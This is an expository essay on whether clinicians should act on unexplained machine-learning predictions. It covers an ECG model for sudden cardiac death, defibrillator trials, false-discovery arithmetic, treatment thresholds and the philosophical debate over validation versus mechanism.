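The new analysis also showed that the sign explains little of the prediction. Each of the two measurements in aVL had an AUC of only 0.58. Among the 1.8% of ECGs with the most extreme values, about 1.5% preceded a sudden cardiac death within a year, which is three times the average but far below the 6.1% in the group the full model selected. The team replied that they had highlighted the sign because it suggests hypotheses about the heart, not because it predicts well.

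In *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG*, an episode of the Code & Cure podcast, an emergency physician says she wants to know about a new sign so she can look for it when someone has fainted. If she relied on the slurred wave alone, her test would be much weaker than the model. Knowing about the slur also would not explain most of the model's high-risk predictions to her.

### Is it only left axis deviation?

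The second referee pointed out that a missing S wave in aVL often accompanies left axis deviation and a block in one branch of the heart's electrical conduction system. Doctors can already recognise both, so the missing S wave might reflect a known abnormality rather than a new one.

Obermeyer and colleagues had already adjusted for the heart's electrical axis, along with heart rate and the usual ECG intervals, and now showed the results separately. In aVL, a first difference one standard deviation lower was associated with an annual risk of sudden cardiac death about 0.10 percentage points higher. The corresponding figure for the axis was 0.08, and the average risk was 0.52%. The slur therefore seems to add about as much information as the axis.

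After the same adjustment, the second difference in aVL still predicted recorded arrhythmias, but its association with sudden death was small enough to be due to chance. The team's summary that both kinds of measurement were significant "in the majority of regressions" is accurate for the 12 leads taken together, but the evidence for aVL comes mostly from the first difference.

The second referee was also disappointed that the team would not release the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. The team cited uncertainty about how European privacy law applies and said they hoped to reconsider after publication. They noted that anyone can calculate the slurring measurements from an ordinary ECG. Independent researchers can therefore check the slurring finding, but not the far more accurate model that led to it.

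### A possible link to scarring

The team proposes diffuse fibrosis, fine scarring spread through the heart muscle, as the mechanism. Normally the electrical wave travels through the muscle in an orderly front. Scattered scar tissue could break up that front, so that the signal in aVL declines gradually instead of dropping sharply. The same disruption could allow a fatal arrhythmia to start. Such widespread scarring would also explain why the information appears in nearly every lead.

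Some of the patients had magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the heart. According to the slides, a third of the high-risk patients' scans showed mild, diffuse traces of a contrast dye that lingers in scar tissue, and none of the other patients' scans did. This is weak support for the hypothesis. Doctors had ordered the scans for their own reasons, so the scanned patients may not be typical, and two-thirds of the high-risk scans did not show the pattern. Fibrosis could also accompany some other cause of both the slur and the deaths.

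Obermeyer calls the link preliminary, and the slide on fibrosis includes the line "Cardiologist reaction: meh". Biopsies would be a better test, because a pathologist could compare the amount of scarring with the shape of the wave. According to the slides, the team is linking its data to biopsy results from Lund in Sweden.

The first referee found the hypothesis "intriguing and biologically plausible" but wanted the paper to label it as speculation, and the team agreed. Neither referee required a mechanism for publication. Their demands mostly concerned the evidence for the prediction, such as calibration, subgroup results and the number of patients, and whether the visible sign was robust and new. The file contains only the second referee's verdict on the revision. This referee praised the paper and had no further comments on it, but found weaknesses in the code's documentation and recommended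 improvements.

The referees who made these judgements may not treat patients. Scientific American identifies one as Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer, and the rest remain anonymous. A referee decides whether a finding deserves publication, which requires less certainty than deciding to operate.

### Further tests without believing the AI

Sumeet Chugh, who directs the Center for Cardiac Arrest Prevention at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, told Scientific American that the research is important but that "there is much more research to be done" before doctors use such findings to select people for defibrillators. Chugh helped to develop an earlier network for the same purpose, so his caution is not hostility to machine learning. *An ECG-based artificial intelligence model for assessment of sudden cardiac death risk* (Holmstrom, Chugh and colleagues, 2024) describes that network, which was trained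 on 1,827 ECGs from people who later died suddenly.

Obermeyer does not recommend implanting defibrillators based on the model either. He suggests using it to decide who should have further tests, and says this way "you don't have to believe the AI at all". His team plans to run the model on ECGs already stored in hospitals in Sweden, the United States and Taiwan. Flagged patients, and some low-risk patients for comparison, will be able to wear a patch that records their heart rhythm for two to four weeks.

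This approach worked in trials of ECG models for low ejection fraction, where an ultrasound could confirm the prediction. It works less well here because many flagged patients have a normal ejection fraction, and the patch detects an arrhythmia only if one happens while the patient is wearing it.

The American figures give a rough idea of how often that would happen. If 29.1% of the riskiest patients have an episode in a year and the episodes are spread evenly, about 1.3% would have one in two weeks and 2.6% in four. Continuous monitoring would also find brief episodes that hospitals never record, so the actual share could be considerably higher. Even so, most flagged patients would probably have a normal recording, and their doctors would still have to decide whether to believe the AI.

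### Why the benefit of defibrillators is not proof

Some high-risk patients already had defibrillators, and the published paper reports that they were 54.4% less likely to die of sudden cardiac death than expected. The table in the slides shows how the team calculated an almost identical pre-publication figure. It splits the yearly risk of sudden cardiac death into parts:

- baseline risk: 0.44%
- added risk for a high-risk ECG: 5.41 percentage points
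- added risk for people with a defibrillator: 0.54 points
- change for people with both: −3.43 points

Without the last part, the expected risk for a high-risk patient with a defibrillator would be 0.44 + 5.41 + 0.54 = 6.39%. The observed risk was 3.43 percentage points lower, or about 54% lower in relative terms (3.43 ÷ 6.39).

The third part puzzled the second referee because it seems to mean that defibrillators make sudden death more likely. The team replied that doctors give defibrillators to people they believe are in danger, often for reasons that the ECG does not capture. That is surely right, but it means that doctors' choices strongly affect the numbers. The calculation assumes that those choices affect high-risk and low-risk patients in the same way.

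The figures for deaths from all causes suggest that they do not. Among high-risk patients, the same method gives an estimated fall of 13.7 percentage points in yearly mortality from the combination of a high-risk ECG and a defibrillator. The expected risk of sudden cardiac death in this group was 6.4%, so preventing all of those deaths would lower total mortality by at most 6.4 points. Unless death certificates miss many sudden deaths, at least half of the apparent benefit must come from something else. The most likely explanation is that doctors did not implant defibrillators in people who were dying of cancer or other illnesses, so the patients who received them were already healthier. The same bias may have inflated the 54.4% figure, though it is hard to say by how much.

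Obermeyer and colleagues reasonably defend their method by pointing out that, for people with reduced ejection fraction, it gives an answer close to that of randomised trials. This is a useful check, but it doesn't guarantee that the method works for the ECG group, where other causes of death are much more common. The team agrees that only randomised trials can establish the benefit.

### What a trial would settle

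A marker that predicts death may not identify who will benefit from a defibrillator. The American College of Cardiology's *REFINE-ICD* (2025) reports a trial that tested nearly 2,000 heart attack survivors for two ECG markers of electrical instability. People with both markers died at 2.6 times the rate of the others. The investigators then randomly assigned 597 people who had both markers and a moderately reduced ejection fraction to receive a defibrillator or drugs alone. Over about six years, 24.5% of the defibrillator group died, compared with 21.3% of those assigned to drugs alone.

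Both markers had a plausible physiological basis, but the trial still failed. That doesn't mean Obermeyer's model would fail too. Only 3.8% of the trial's control group died suddenly over the whole period, well under 1% a year, so a defibrillator had few deaths to prevent. In the new model's high-risk group, the rate is 7% a year. Other researchers abandoned a planned defibrillator trial in people with an ejection fraction above 35%, partly because no available predictor was good enough, according to the registry entry for *Personalised Risk scOre For Implantation of Defibrillators in Patients With Preserved LVEF>35%*. The ECG model might now make such a trial possible.

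JMM and his co-authors describe the trial they want. Researchers would screen people who have no current reason for a defibrillator, and randomly assign those with a high-risk ECG to receive one immediately or continue with usual care. People in the usual-care group could still get a defibrillator if they later met the ordinary criteria, because the model is useful only if it identifies them before their doctors would have. The trial would measure deaths from any cause.

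Deaths from other causes would greatly increase the number of people this trial needs. Suppose a defibrillator prevents half of the sudden deaths and so lowers yearly mortality by 3.5 percentage points. If 10% of the control group would die within a year, a one-year trial would need about 970 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If 29% would die, as in the pre-publication data, it would need about 2,530 per group. Researchers could reduce the number by following people longer or by excluding those already seriously ill, and doctors would probably insist on the exclusion anyway.

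Randomised trials can test whether acting on an ECG prediction helps patients. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* tested alerts from a different model. The alerts reduced cardiac deaths among high-risk patients from 2.4% to 0.2%, although the investigators could not fully explain how. A defibrillator trial could likewise show that people with high-risk ECGs live longer with the device, without showing what causes the slurred wave. If the trial found no benefit, the slur could still be a sign of scarring in people whom a defibrillator does not save.

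## The cost of rejecting real findings against the cost of accepting false ones

A clinician who waits for proof of an unexplained prediction may lose patients who could have been saved, but acting on it immediately may mean giving people treatment that doesn't help them. Case histories don't show how often each error happens, but a simple calculation can show what determines which error does more harm. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured most of them for clinical machine learning.

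### A thousand candidate associations

Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible associations between patient features and an outcome, and 50 of them are real. With 80% power, their study detects an average of 40 of the 50 real associations. With a 5% false-positive rate, it also reports an average of 47.5 of the 950 associations that are not real. More than half of the reported associations are therefore false, even if the researchers made no mistakes.

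Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, put this in general form. If R is the ratio of real to non-existent associations among those tested, then:

share of findings that are real = (power × R) ÷ (power × R + false-positive rate)

Here R is 50 ÷ 950, and the share is 46%. The share depends heavily on R, and would be 7% with only 5 real associations among the 1,000 and 80% with 200. Ulrich and Miller (2020) likewise conclude in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* that the base rate of true effects is the main reason some fields replicate their results more often than others. A team that gives an algorithm every entry in the medical record probably has a much lower R than one that tests a few measurements chosen by specialists.

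Suppose clinicians screen the 87.5 findings for plausibility, and pass 60% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. They then accept 24 real findings and 9.5 false ones, so 72% of the accepted findings are real, but they reject 16 real ones. If researchers instead repeat the study on independent data, 32 real findings and about 2.4 false ones replicate. Of these, 93% are real, and only eight real findings are lost. On these numbers, replication is better than the plausibility screen in both respects.

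Screening does save work. Without it, researchers retest 87.5 findings to confirm 32 real ones, or 2.7 for each. If clinicians screen first, researchers retest 33.5 and confirm about 19, or 1.7 for each. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence*, the psychologist Richard Shiffrin thinks the danger of publishing unlikely results is exaggerated, because researchers ignore most of them and follow up the few that seem important. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, also a psychologist, fears that false findings could become so common that nobody can tell which ones to follow up. For clinical predictions, the value of screening probably depends on what the next test costs. Running a finished model on another hospital's records is cheap enough to do for many strange associations, but a randomised trial is not.

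Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended Ioannidis's formula to repeated studies. If R, the odds that an association is real before any study is done, is 0.1, and at least three of ten studies with 80% power find the association, the chance that it is real is 90%. They also cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently. Some of the other 160 may be real effects that small studies missed, but the survey is a warning that searching among very many candidates can produce many false findings.

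### When both hospitals share the flaw

The 93% figure is correct only if a false finding is no more likely to pass the second study than it was to pass the first. An artefact that exists at both hospitals is more likely to pass. Suppose half of the 47.5 false findings come from such artefacts, and each of these passes the second study 80% of the time, as a real association does. About 19 artefacts then survive, along with 1.2 chance findings, and the share of surviving findings that are real falls to 61%.

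| | Real | False | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One study | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| One study, then plausibility screen | 24 | 9.5 | 72% |
| Two independent studies | 32 | 2.4 | 93% |
| Two independent studies, then screen | 19.2 | 0.5 | 98% |
| Two studies with shared artefacts | 32 | 20.2 | 61% |
| Two studies with shared artefacts, then screen | 19.2 | 4.0 | 83% |

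Larger samples would not solve this problem. They help researchers eliminate chance findings, but an artefact is a real regularity in the records and becomes more statistically significant as records accumulate. Ioannidis warns that very large and highly significant effects may often be signs of bias. In *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, McElreath and Smaldino (2015) use a mathematical model of research to argue that the factors that make initial findings unreliable also make replications unreliable.

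The plausibility screen is worth applying after the second study mainly when the two studies share artefacts. Clinicians who apply it discard 12.8 real findings whether or not they do. If the studies are independent, the screen removes only 1.9 false findings, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a false finding does nearly seven times as much harm as accepting a real one does good. If the studies share artefacts, it removes about 16 false findings, and the harm need only be about 0.8 times the good.

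This assumes that clinicians recognise artefacts as easily as they recognise chance findings. Some artefacts look plausible, as when clinicians accepted diagnoses of pneumonia from a model that was relying on the patient's age. If clinicians accepted 60% of artefacts, the same share as for real associations, the screen would raise the share of real findings only from 61% to 62%, and they would reject 12.8 real ones. Clinicians are more likely to reject only the artefacts if they ask "Could our way of testing or treating these patients have produced this?" than if they ask "Do I know a mechanism for this?", which will lead them to reject discoveries as well.

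Researchers disagree about how much bias to assume. Ioannidis used *u* for the proportion of analyses that are reported as positive among those that should have been negative. If *u* is 10%, the first study of the 1,000 candidates produces 41 real and about 138 false findings, and the share that are real falls from 46% to 23%. He estimated that a finding from a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology has about a 20% chance of being true when R is 1:10. His formula gives that result if *u* is 30%, but gives 62% if there is no bias.

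Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but found Ioannidis's argument partly circular. In their view, his model weakens the evidence from every study so severely that no study could provide more than modest evidence for an effect. Ioannidis (2007), in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that even without bias, most findings from research that is neither randomised nor large would probably have less than a 50% chance of being true. The arithmetic is not in dispute, but the formula cannot supply the number a clinician would most want, which is how many of a machine-learning model's unfamiliar associations are artefacts.

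### How sure is sure enough?

A finding with a 61% chance of being real may be good enough for one decision and much too weak for another. Let *p* be the probability that acting is right, B the benefit of acting when it is right, and H the harm of acting when it is wrong. On average, acting gains *p*B and loses (1 − *p*)H. It is better than doing nothing when *p*B is greater than (1 − *p*)H, which means when *p* exceeds:

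p* = H ÷ (H + B)

If B is nine times H, the clinician should act at any probability above 10%. If B and H are equal, the threshold is 50%.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this approach to medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat immediately above the upper one, and test in between. Many unexplained predictions belong in the middle range, if a suitable test exists.

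Doctors seem to behave roughly as the formula recommends. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of pulmonary embolism and leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell. A model that combined the formula with intuition and anticipated regret fitted their choices better than the formula alone. However, their instructions were to treat if the probability of disease exceeded a stated number, so their answers may follow the formula more closely than doctors' decisions on a ward do.

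### An ultrasound and a defibrillator

For an ultrasound that looks for a low ejection fraction, H is the cost, time and worry of a scan that turns out normal, and B is the benefit of finding a weak heart that doctors can treat. As an illustration, if B is 19 times H, p* is 5%.

Doubts about the model will often make no difference to this decision. Imagine a doctor who thinks there is only a 30% chance that the model works at this hospital. If it works, 40% of flagged patients have a low ejection fraction, and if it doesn't, 2% do. The probability for a flagged patient is then:

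0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 2% ≈ 13%

This is well above 5%, so the doctor should order the scan despite thinking that the model probably doesn't work.

A defibrillator needs a slightly different formula, because the ECG model predicts the very event that the device is meant to prevent. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that applying the original formula here would count sudden death twice, once as the disease and again as the harm from leaving it untreated. They instead compare the harm of treatment with the number of events it prevents. If M is the patient's risk without treatment and treatment removes a fraction RRR (the relative risk reduction), the benefit is M × RRR. Treatment is worthwhile when M exceeds:

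M* = harm of treatment ÷ RRR

Guidelines suggest roughly where doctors set this threshold. *Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy management* reviews recommendations for people with abnormally thick heart muscle. One is that doctors should consider a defibrillator when the five-year risk of sudden cardiac death is 6% or more, after weighing lifelong complications and the risk of dying from something else. That is about 1.2% a year. If the device prevents half of these deaths, the threshold implies that its harms are as bad as 0.6 deaths per 100 patients a year.

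Published complication rates allow a rough check of this threshold, though they leave out the cost of the device and the burden of living with it. *Cost-effectiveness of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators for primary prevention in heart failure*, a Japanese analysis, uses yearly rates of 0.69% for hospital admission with an infection, 0.74% for admission because a lead has failed, and 0.9% for inappropriate shocks. Together these make about 2.3 complications per 100 patients a year, so the threshold implies that each is roughly a quarter as bad as a death. *Incidence and Predictors of Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Therapies After Generator Replacement* pools data on 31,640 patients and reports higher rates, with 2.32 inappropriate shocks and 1.56 procedural complications per 100 patients a year. At those rates, the same weighting would put the threshold at about 2% a year.

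People with a high-risk ECG had a 7% yearly rate of sudden cardiac death in the Swedish data, far above either threshold. A doctor who gives the model a 30% chance of being right, and otherwise assumes the average risk of about 0.5%, should estimate a yearly risk of about 2.5%. This is still above both thresholds, so doubt about whether the association is real would not by itself justify refusing the device.

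A better reason to refuse is doubt about RRR. If a defibrillator prevents only a tenth of these patients' sudden deaths instead of half, the threshold rises from 1.2% to 6%, and the doctor's estimate of 2.5% is well below that. The Japanese analysis cites trials in which defibrillators lowered the death rate by about 31%, but those trials were in other groups of patients, and the debate over the ECG model is largely about whether the device would help the people the model flags. A trial or knowledge of what causes the deaths would help doctors estimate RRR.

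Even a well-understood signal can fail to justify treatment. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* describes a trial of CA-125, a blood protein that often rises when ovarian cancer returns. Detecting the rise let doctors start chemotherapy earlier, but patients did not live longer. When B is close to zero, p* is close to 100%, and better predictions will not help. The review recommends stating what should happen above and below an action threshold, and whether the action is reversible. Doctors in the paediatric clot trial could stop heparin if a child bled, whereas implanting a defibrillator is harder to reverse.

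### Inductive risk

Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner's classic 1953 argument, which *Inductive Risk* quotes, is that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. Rudner thought this decision depended on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake". Heather Douglas later argued that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and set burdens of proof accordingly.

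Some philosophers reply that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do with it. This would suit medicine fairly well, since a developer could report a risk of 7% and leave the doctor and patient to apply their own threshold. But developers make some of these decisions before any doctor sees a prediction, when they choose which candidate associations to keep. Choosing a 5% false-positive rate already involves a judgement about which error is worse. A risk score also doesn't usually come with the probability that the association behind it is an artefact, which the doctor would need to make the calculations above.

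Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that researchers need stronger external validation and greater transparency about the model when an error would be more serious. Both are ways of raising *p*. Under the threshold formula, clinicians could also lower p* by finding a less harmful action.

People can therefore reasonably judge the same association by different standards. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, suggest that exploratory researchers can accept a correlation with only a loose connection to existing knowledge, because insisting on more would prevent discoveries. When patients' health is at stake, Nyrup and Robinson lean toward accepted knowledge and practice. This difference in standards may explain much of the disagreement in Zurich, where the developers wanted unknown patterns and the doctors wanted established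 ones. A developer who keeps white blood cells in a research model risks wasting a study, while a doctor who acts on them risks ordering an unnecessary emergency scan.

However, the rule of favoring accepted practice is too general. It fits the defibrillator better than the ultrasound, because accepted practice can also harm patients if it leaves a treatable disease undiagnosed.

### Combining a prediction with other findings

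At the bedside, a clinician usually has other findings besides the prediction. The standard way to combine them is with likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how common it is among people with the disease divided by how common it is among people without it. If a model flags 60% of people with a disease and 10% of those without it, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 6. The clinician converts the initial probability into odds and multiplies:

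final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio of finding 1 × likelihood ratio of finding 2

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having the disease, or odds of 1 to 9. The model flags the patient, which has a likelihood ratio of 6, and a blood test is abnormal, which has a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the initial odds by both ratios gives final odds of 24 to 9, or a probability of 73%.

Multiplying by both ratios is correct only if the two findings are independent both among people with the disease and among people without it. If the model already uses the blood test, and its flag contains all the information in the result, the result adds nothing. The final odds are then 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. With a treatment threshold of 50%, the clinician who multiplied by both ratios would treat a patient who should not have been treated.

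Most pairs of findings partly overlap. In that case, the second number should be the blood test's likelihood ratio among patients the model has already flagged. If 60% of flagged patients with the disease and 40% of flagged patients without it have an abnormal result, the ratio is 1.5 instead of 4, and the final probability is 50%.

Nyrup and Robinson explain why a missing mechanism makes this difficult. They discuss a model from a hospital in Beijing that uses brain scans and a few clinical facts to predict whether patients with severe brain injuries will regain consciousness. They imagine a doctor who also orders a blood test for an enzyme associated with recovery. If the brain activity measured by the model produces the enzyme, a positive blood test adds little to a favourable prediction. If a separate process produces it, the two results together are much stronger evidence.

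Researchers could measure the overlap directly, but not for every combination, since twenty findings make 190 pairs, not counting groups of three. A doctor who knows the mechanisms can sensibly guess which findings overlap, but has little basis for guessing when an association is unfamiliar. A missing mechanism can therefore cause errors even when the model's predictions are accurate.

### Counting the same evidence twice

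Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a physician who doesn't realise that an AI recommendation already accounts for key test results, and so counts them twice. They call this kind of mistake correlation neglect, which is treating the AI's advice as independent of one's own information when both rely partly on the same evidence.

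Radiologists seem to give accurate AI predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's estimates and the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their performance on average. Their assessments improved when the AI's estimates were confident and got worse when they were uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, did help. The radiologists' answers best fitted a statistical model in which they gave the AI too little weight and treated its estimate as independent of their own reading.

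Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the information better, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. That conclusion is harder to apply to unfamiliar associations. The study judged accuracy by the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test. An AI would therefore have been marked wrong for using a genuine sign that those experts didn't know.

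Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, show mathematically that a more capable AI can make a person less accurate if the person already has most of the AI's evidence and counts it again. The loss is small in their model. If a doctor who is right 80% of the time alone already has all of the AI's evidence but still gives its advice full weight, their formula implies that the doctor's accuracy falls to about 79% at worst. They also find that distrust can partly compensate for double counting, so a sceptical clinician may do better than a trusting one without having a good reason to be sceptical. Their main results assume that disease and health are equally likely and that both kinds of error are equally bad. Double counting could do more harm when a patient is close to the threshold for a dangerous treatment, because it makes the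 doctor too confident.

Clinicians can also doubt a prediction for reasons the model has already taken into account. Suppose a well-calibrated model estimates a 30% risk for a patient, using the facts that the patient is young and has normal blood pressure. A doctor who lowers the estimate to 10% because of those same facts is counting them twice. The doctor may be right to lower it because the patient looks well, if nothing in the record conveys how the patient looks.

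The same mistake can affect judgements about the association itself. Among the 1,000 candidates, a finding that passed two independent studies had a 93% chance of being real, and that figure already accounts for the fact that only 5% of the candidates were real. A doctor who then thinks "but most associations like this are false" and applies the 5% base rate again will arrive at 41%. The lack of a mechanism is a legitimate reason to start with a low probability, but doctors should count it only once.

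### Why Semmelweis is a poor guide

People who think doctors are too sceptical often mention Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution after autopsies. The death rate among mothers fell from around 10% to under 2% within about a year. Semmelweis explained, largely correctly, that doctors had been carrying particles from corpses to their patients, but many of his colleagues rejected this, partly because it did not fit the accepted theories of disease.

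His story shows that experts can reject a true finding for lack of a mechanism, with terrible results. It doesn't show how often their rejections are wrong, because that also requires a count of the rejected ideas that were false. In the calculation above, clinicians who screened the results of the first study rejected 16 real findings and 38 false ones, so 70% of their rejections were correct. If later research confirms eight of the 16 and historians write only about those, people will remember only the mistaken rejections.

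False ideas that experts rejected rarely become famous. Ioannidis notes that scientists have often worked in whole fields that, as far as anyone now knows, contained nothing to discover. The gene studies are a better guide than famous stories because they include counts of both failures and successes, though they cover published findings, not ideas that experts had dismissed.

Semmelweis's evidence was also much better than that from a model that predicts death from a blood test, because he had introduced handwashing and seen mortality fall. Handwashing was cheap and almost harmless, and its possible benefit was enormous. If needless washing did one-hundredth as much harm as useful washing did good, p* was about 1%, so even colleagues who thought his theory very improbable should have washed their hands.

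## Whether validation is enough without a mechanism

Philosophers disagree about whether good test results are enough to justify using a prediction that nobody can explain. Part of the disagreement is about what needs explaining. Some writers want an account of how the model reached its output, others want to know why the association holds in the body, and many move between the two without saying so. As a result, an argument that doctors need a mechanism may show only that they need a more readable model.

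### The argument from lithium

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known defence of relying on test results. It has four steps:

1. Doctors already use treatments without knowing how they work.
2. Medicine's theories of disease are often incomplete and sometimes wrong.
3. When theories are this unreliable, careful testing is a better guide than a convincing explanation.
4. Doctors should therefore judge a model by how accurately it performs the task they want it for, even if nobody can explain its output.

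Lithium is the standard example of the first step. Psychiatrists have prescribed it for more than half a century to stabilise patients' moods, but why it works is still uncertain. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and found neither agreement nor a trend over time. They quote a longer list of examples, including paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery, from writers who applied the argument to machine learning in general and who value explanations only as a means to trust and control.

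In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) calls London's view reliabilism and describes the reasoning behind it as a consistency argument. The argument is that doctors should hold models to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. If they accept lithium because it did well in trials, they can't reject a well-tested model merely because nobody can explain it.

For the second step, London points to radical mastectomy. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

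### A plausible mechanism that misled cardiologists

A trial of heart drugs supports the second step even more strongly. A heart attack can leave a patient with frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. These beats can lead to ventricular fibrillation, so cardiologists reasonably expected drugs that suppress them to prevent sudden deaths.

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), investigators checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra heartbeats before randomly assigning the patient to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch gives the final results for two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. Two-thirds of the deaths were due to arrhythmia, which the drugs were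 meant to prevent.

CAST is good evidence that a plausible mechanism can mislead doctors, but it is much weaker evidence for the fourth step. Frequent extra beats after a heart attack were a real warning sign. A model that used them to predict sudden death might have passed external validation, and a doctor who responded by suppressing the beats would still have put patients in danger. No test of the prediction could have revealed that harm, which doctors discovered only through a trial of the treatment.

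Not everyone accepts the usual lesson about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* presents the philosopher Holman's argument that drug companies' financial interests badly distorted the evidence in this case. On that view, the history is not a fair comparison of mechanistic and statistical evidence. Holman may be right about why doctors were so confident, but a randomised trial was still needed to show that they were wrong.

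Doctors also had to decide which other patients the result applied to. Everyone in CAST had had a heart attack within the previous two years. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the finding to many other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence. To judge whether someone with thickened heart muscle faces the same danger, a doctor needs either another trial or some idea of how the drugs caused the deaths.

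### Testing a prediction and testing its use

Drugs and predictions are usually tested differently, which complicates the comparison with lithium. A lithium trial compares people who take the drug with people who don't, so it measures the drug's effects. External validation compares a model's predictions with outcomes and can be done without changing anyone's treatment. The equivalent of a lithium trial would be to give a model's predictions to some doctors and not others, as in the trials of ECG screening.

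London would probably agree. He recommends using each model only for the task on which developers have tested it, and running trials that compare it with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. This standard is considerably stricter than accuracy alone. By this standard, the ECG model for sudden cardiac death is not ready to guide decisions about defibrillators, although its predictions have held up in three countries.

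London applies the same reasoning to the pneumonia model that predicted a low risk for asthmatic patients. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, he argues that critics who call the model biased assume it was meant to estimate patients' risk independently of current medical practice. He thinks a hospital could still use the model to find patients who need more than standard care.

That is logically right, but somebody has to notice what the model is predicting. The developers noticed because they could read the rule about asthma. London thinks they could have avoided the problem by understanding the data and testing the model for its intended use. That might have worked, but a team with an opaque model would have had to ask how doctors treat patients with each of the many characteristics in the records, without knowing which ones mattered.

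### Is an unexplained model like an unexplained drug?

Blackman and Veerapen also quote a philosopher who replies to the lithium example that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient count in favour of it. The doctor can look up who took part in the trials, and would hesitate if they included very few people of the patient's age or ethnicity. With an opaque model, the doctor doesn't know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

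Bjerring and Busch make nearly the same point in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. They imagine a network that relies on a mixture of education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy. Even if someone extracted this list, a doctor could hardly use it to answer a patient's question.

Blackman and Veerapen respond that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in a model's training data, just as with the participants in a drug trial. This addresses the worry about age and ethnicity if the developers publish the relevant figures, but it doesn't show which facts about the patient led to the prediction.

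Neither version of the lithium reply requires a known mechanism in the body, since lithium would fail that test too. A model would meet the reply's standard if a doctor knew exactly which facts it uses and how much weight it gives them, even if nobody knew why those facts predict the illness. The resident in Zurich could already see on the screen that a high white blood cell count had raised the patient's risk, and was suspicious for that reason. The reply is an objection to opaque models and does not apply to readable models with unfamiliar associations.

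A better objection is that a model that works in one place may not work in another. Blackman and Veerapen quote the claim that drug effects in trials carry over to ordinary practice more reliably than model performance does. For example, a model for diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because they were taken in poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this reflects the quality of the algorithm and its training data, which explaining the output would not improve.

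They are right that no explanation would have fixed the lighting. But the example suggests that not knowing why a prediction works is riskier than not knowing why a drug works. However lithium works, it acts inside the patient, whose body does not change when a hospital buys new cameras or moves its blood tests to a different hour. A model's success may depend on such things. More validation may not remove the risk, because many hospitals can share the same artefact.

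In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) also find the comparison with drugs misguided. (Three of the four conducted the interviews with Dutch clinicians.) They point out that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because the operator has to understand how the machine can fail. They add that doctors can temporarily tolerate ignorance about a treatment and still regard that ignorance as a problem to solve.

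Cinà and colleagues' main complaint is that London's supporters present a false choice, since developers can test a model thoroughly and also explain it. For example, developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before anyone pays for a trial. This would save money, but this kind of plausibility screen rejects real findings along with false ones. Cinà and colleagues also concede that explanations are not generally evidence about causes.

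### What a patient needs to know

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, divides the debate into two positions. The Validation View allows a clinician to use an opaque model's output if the model has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and devices. The Explanation View requires the clinician to have an explanation of why the model produced that output.

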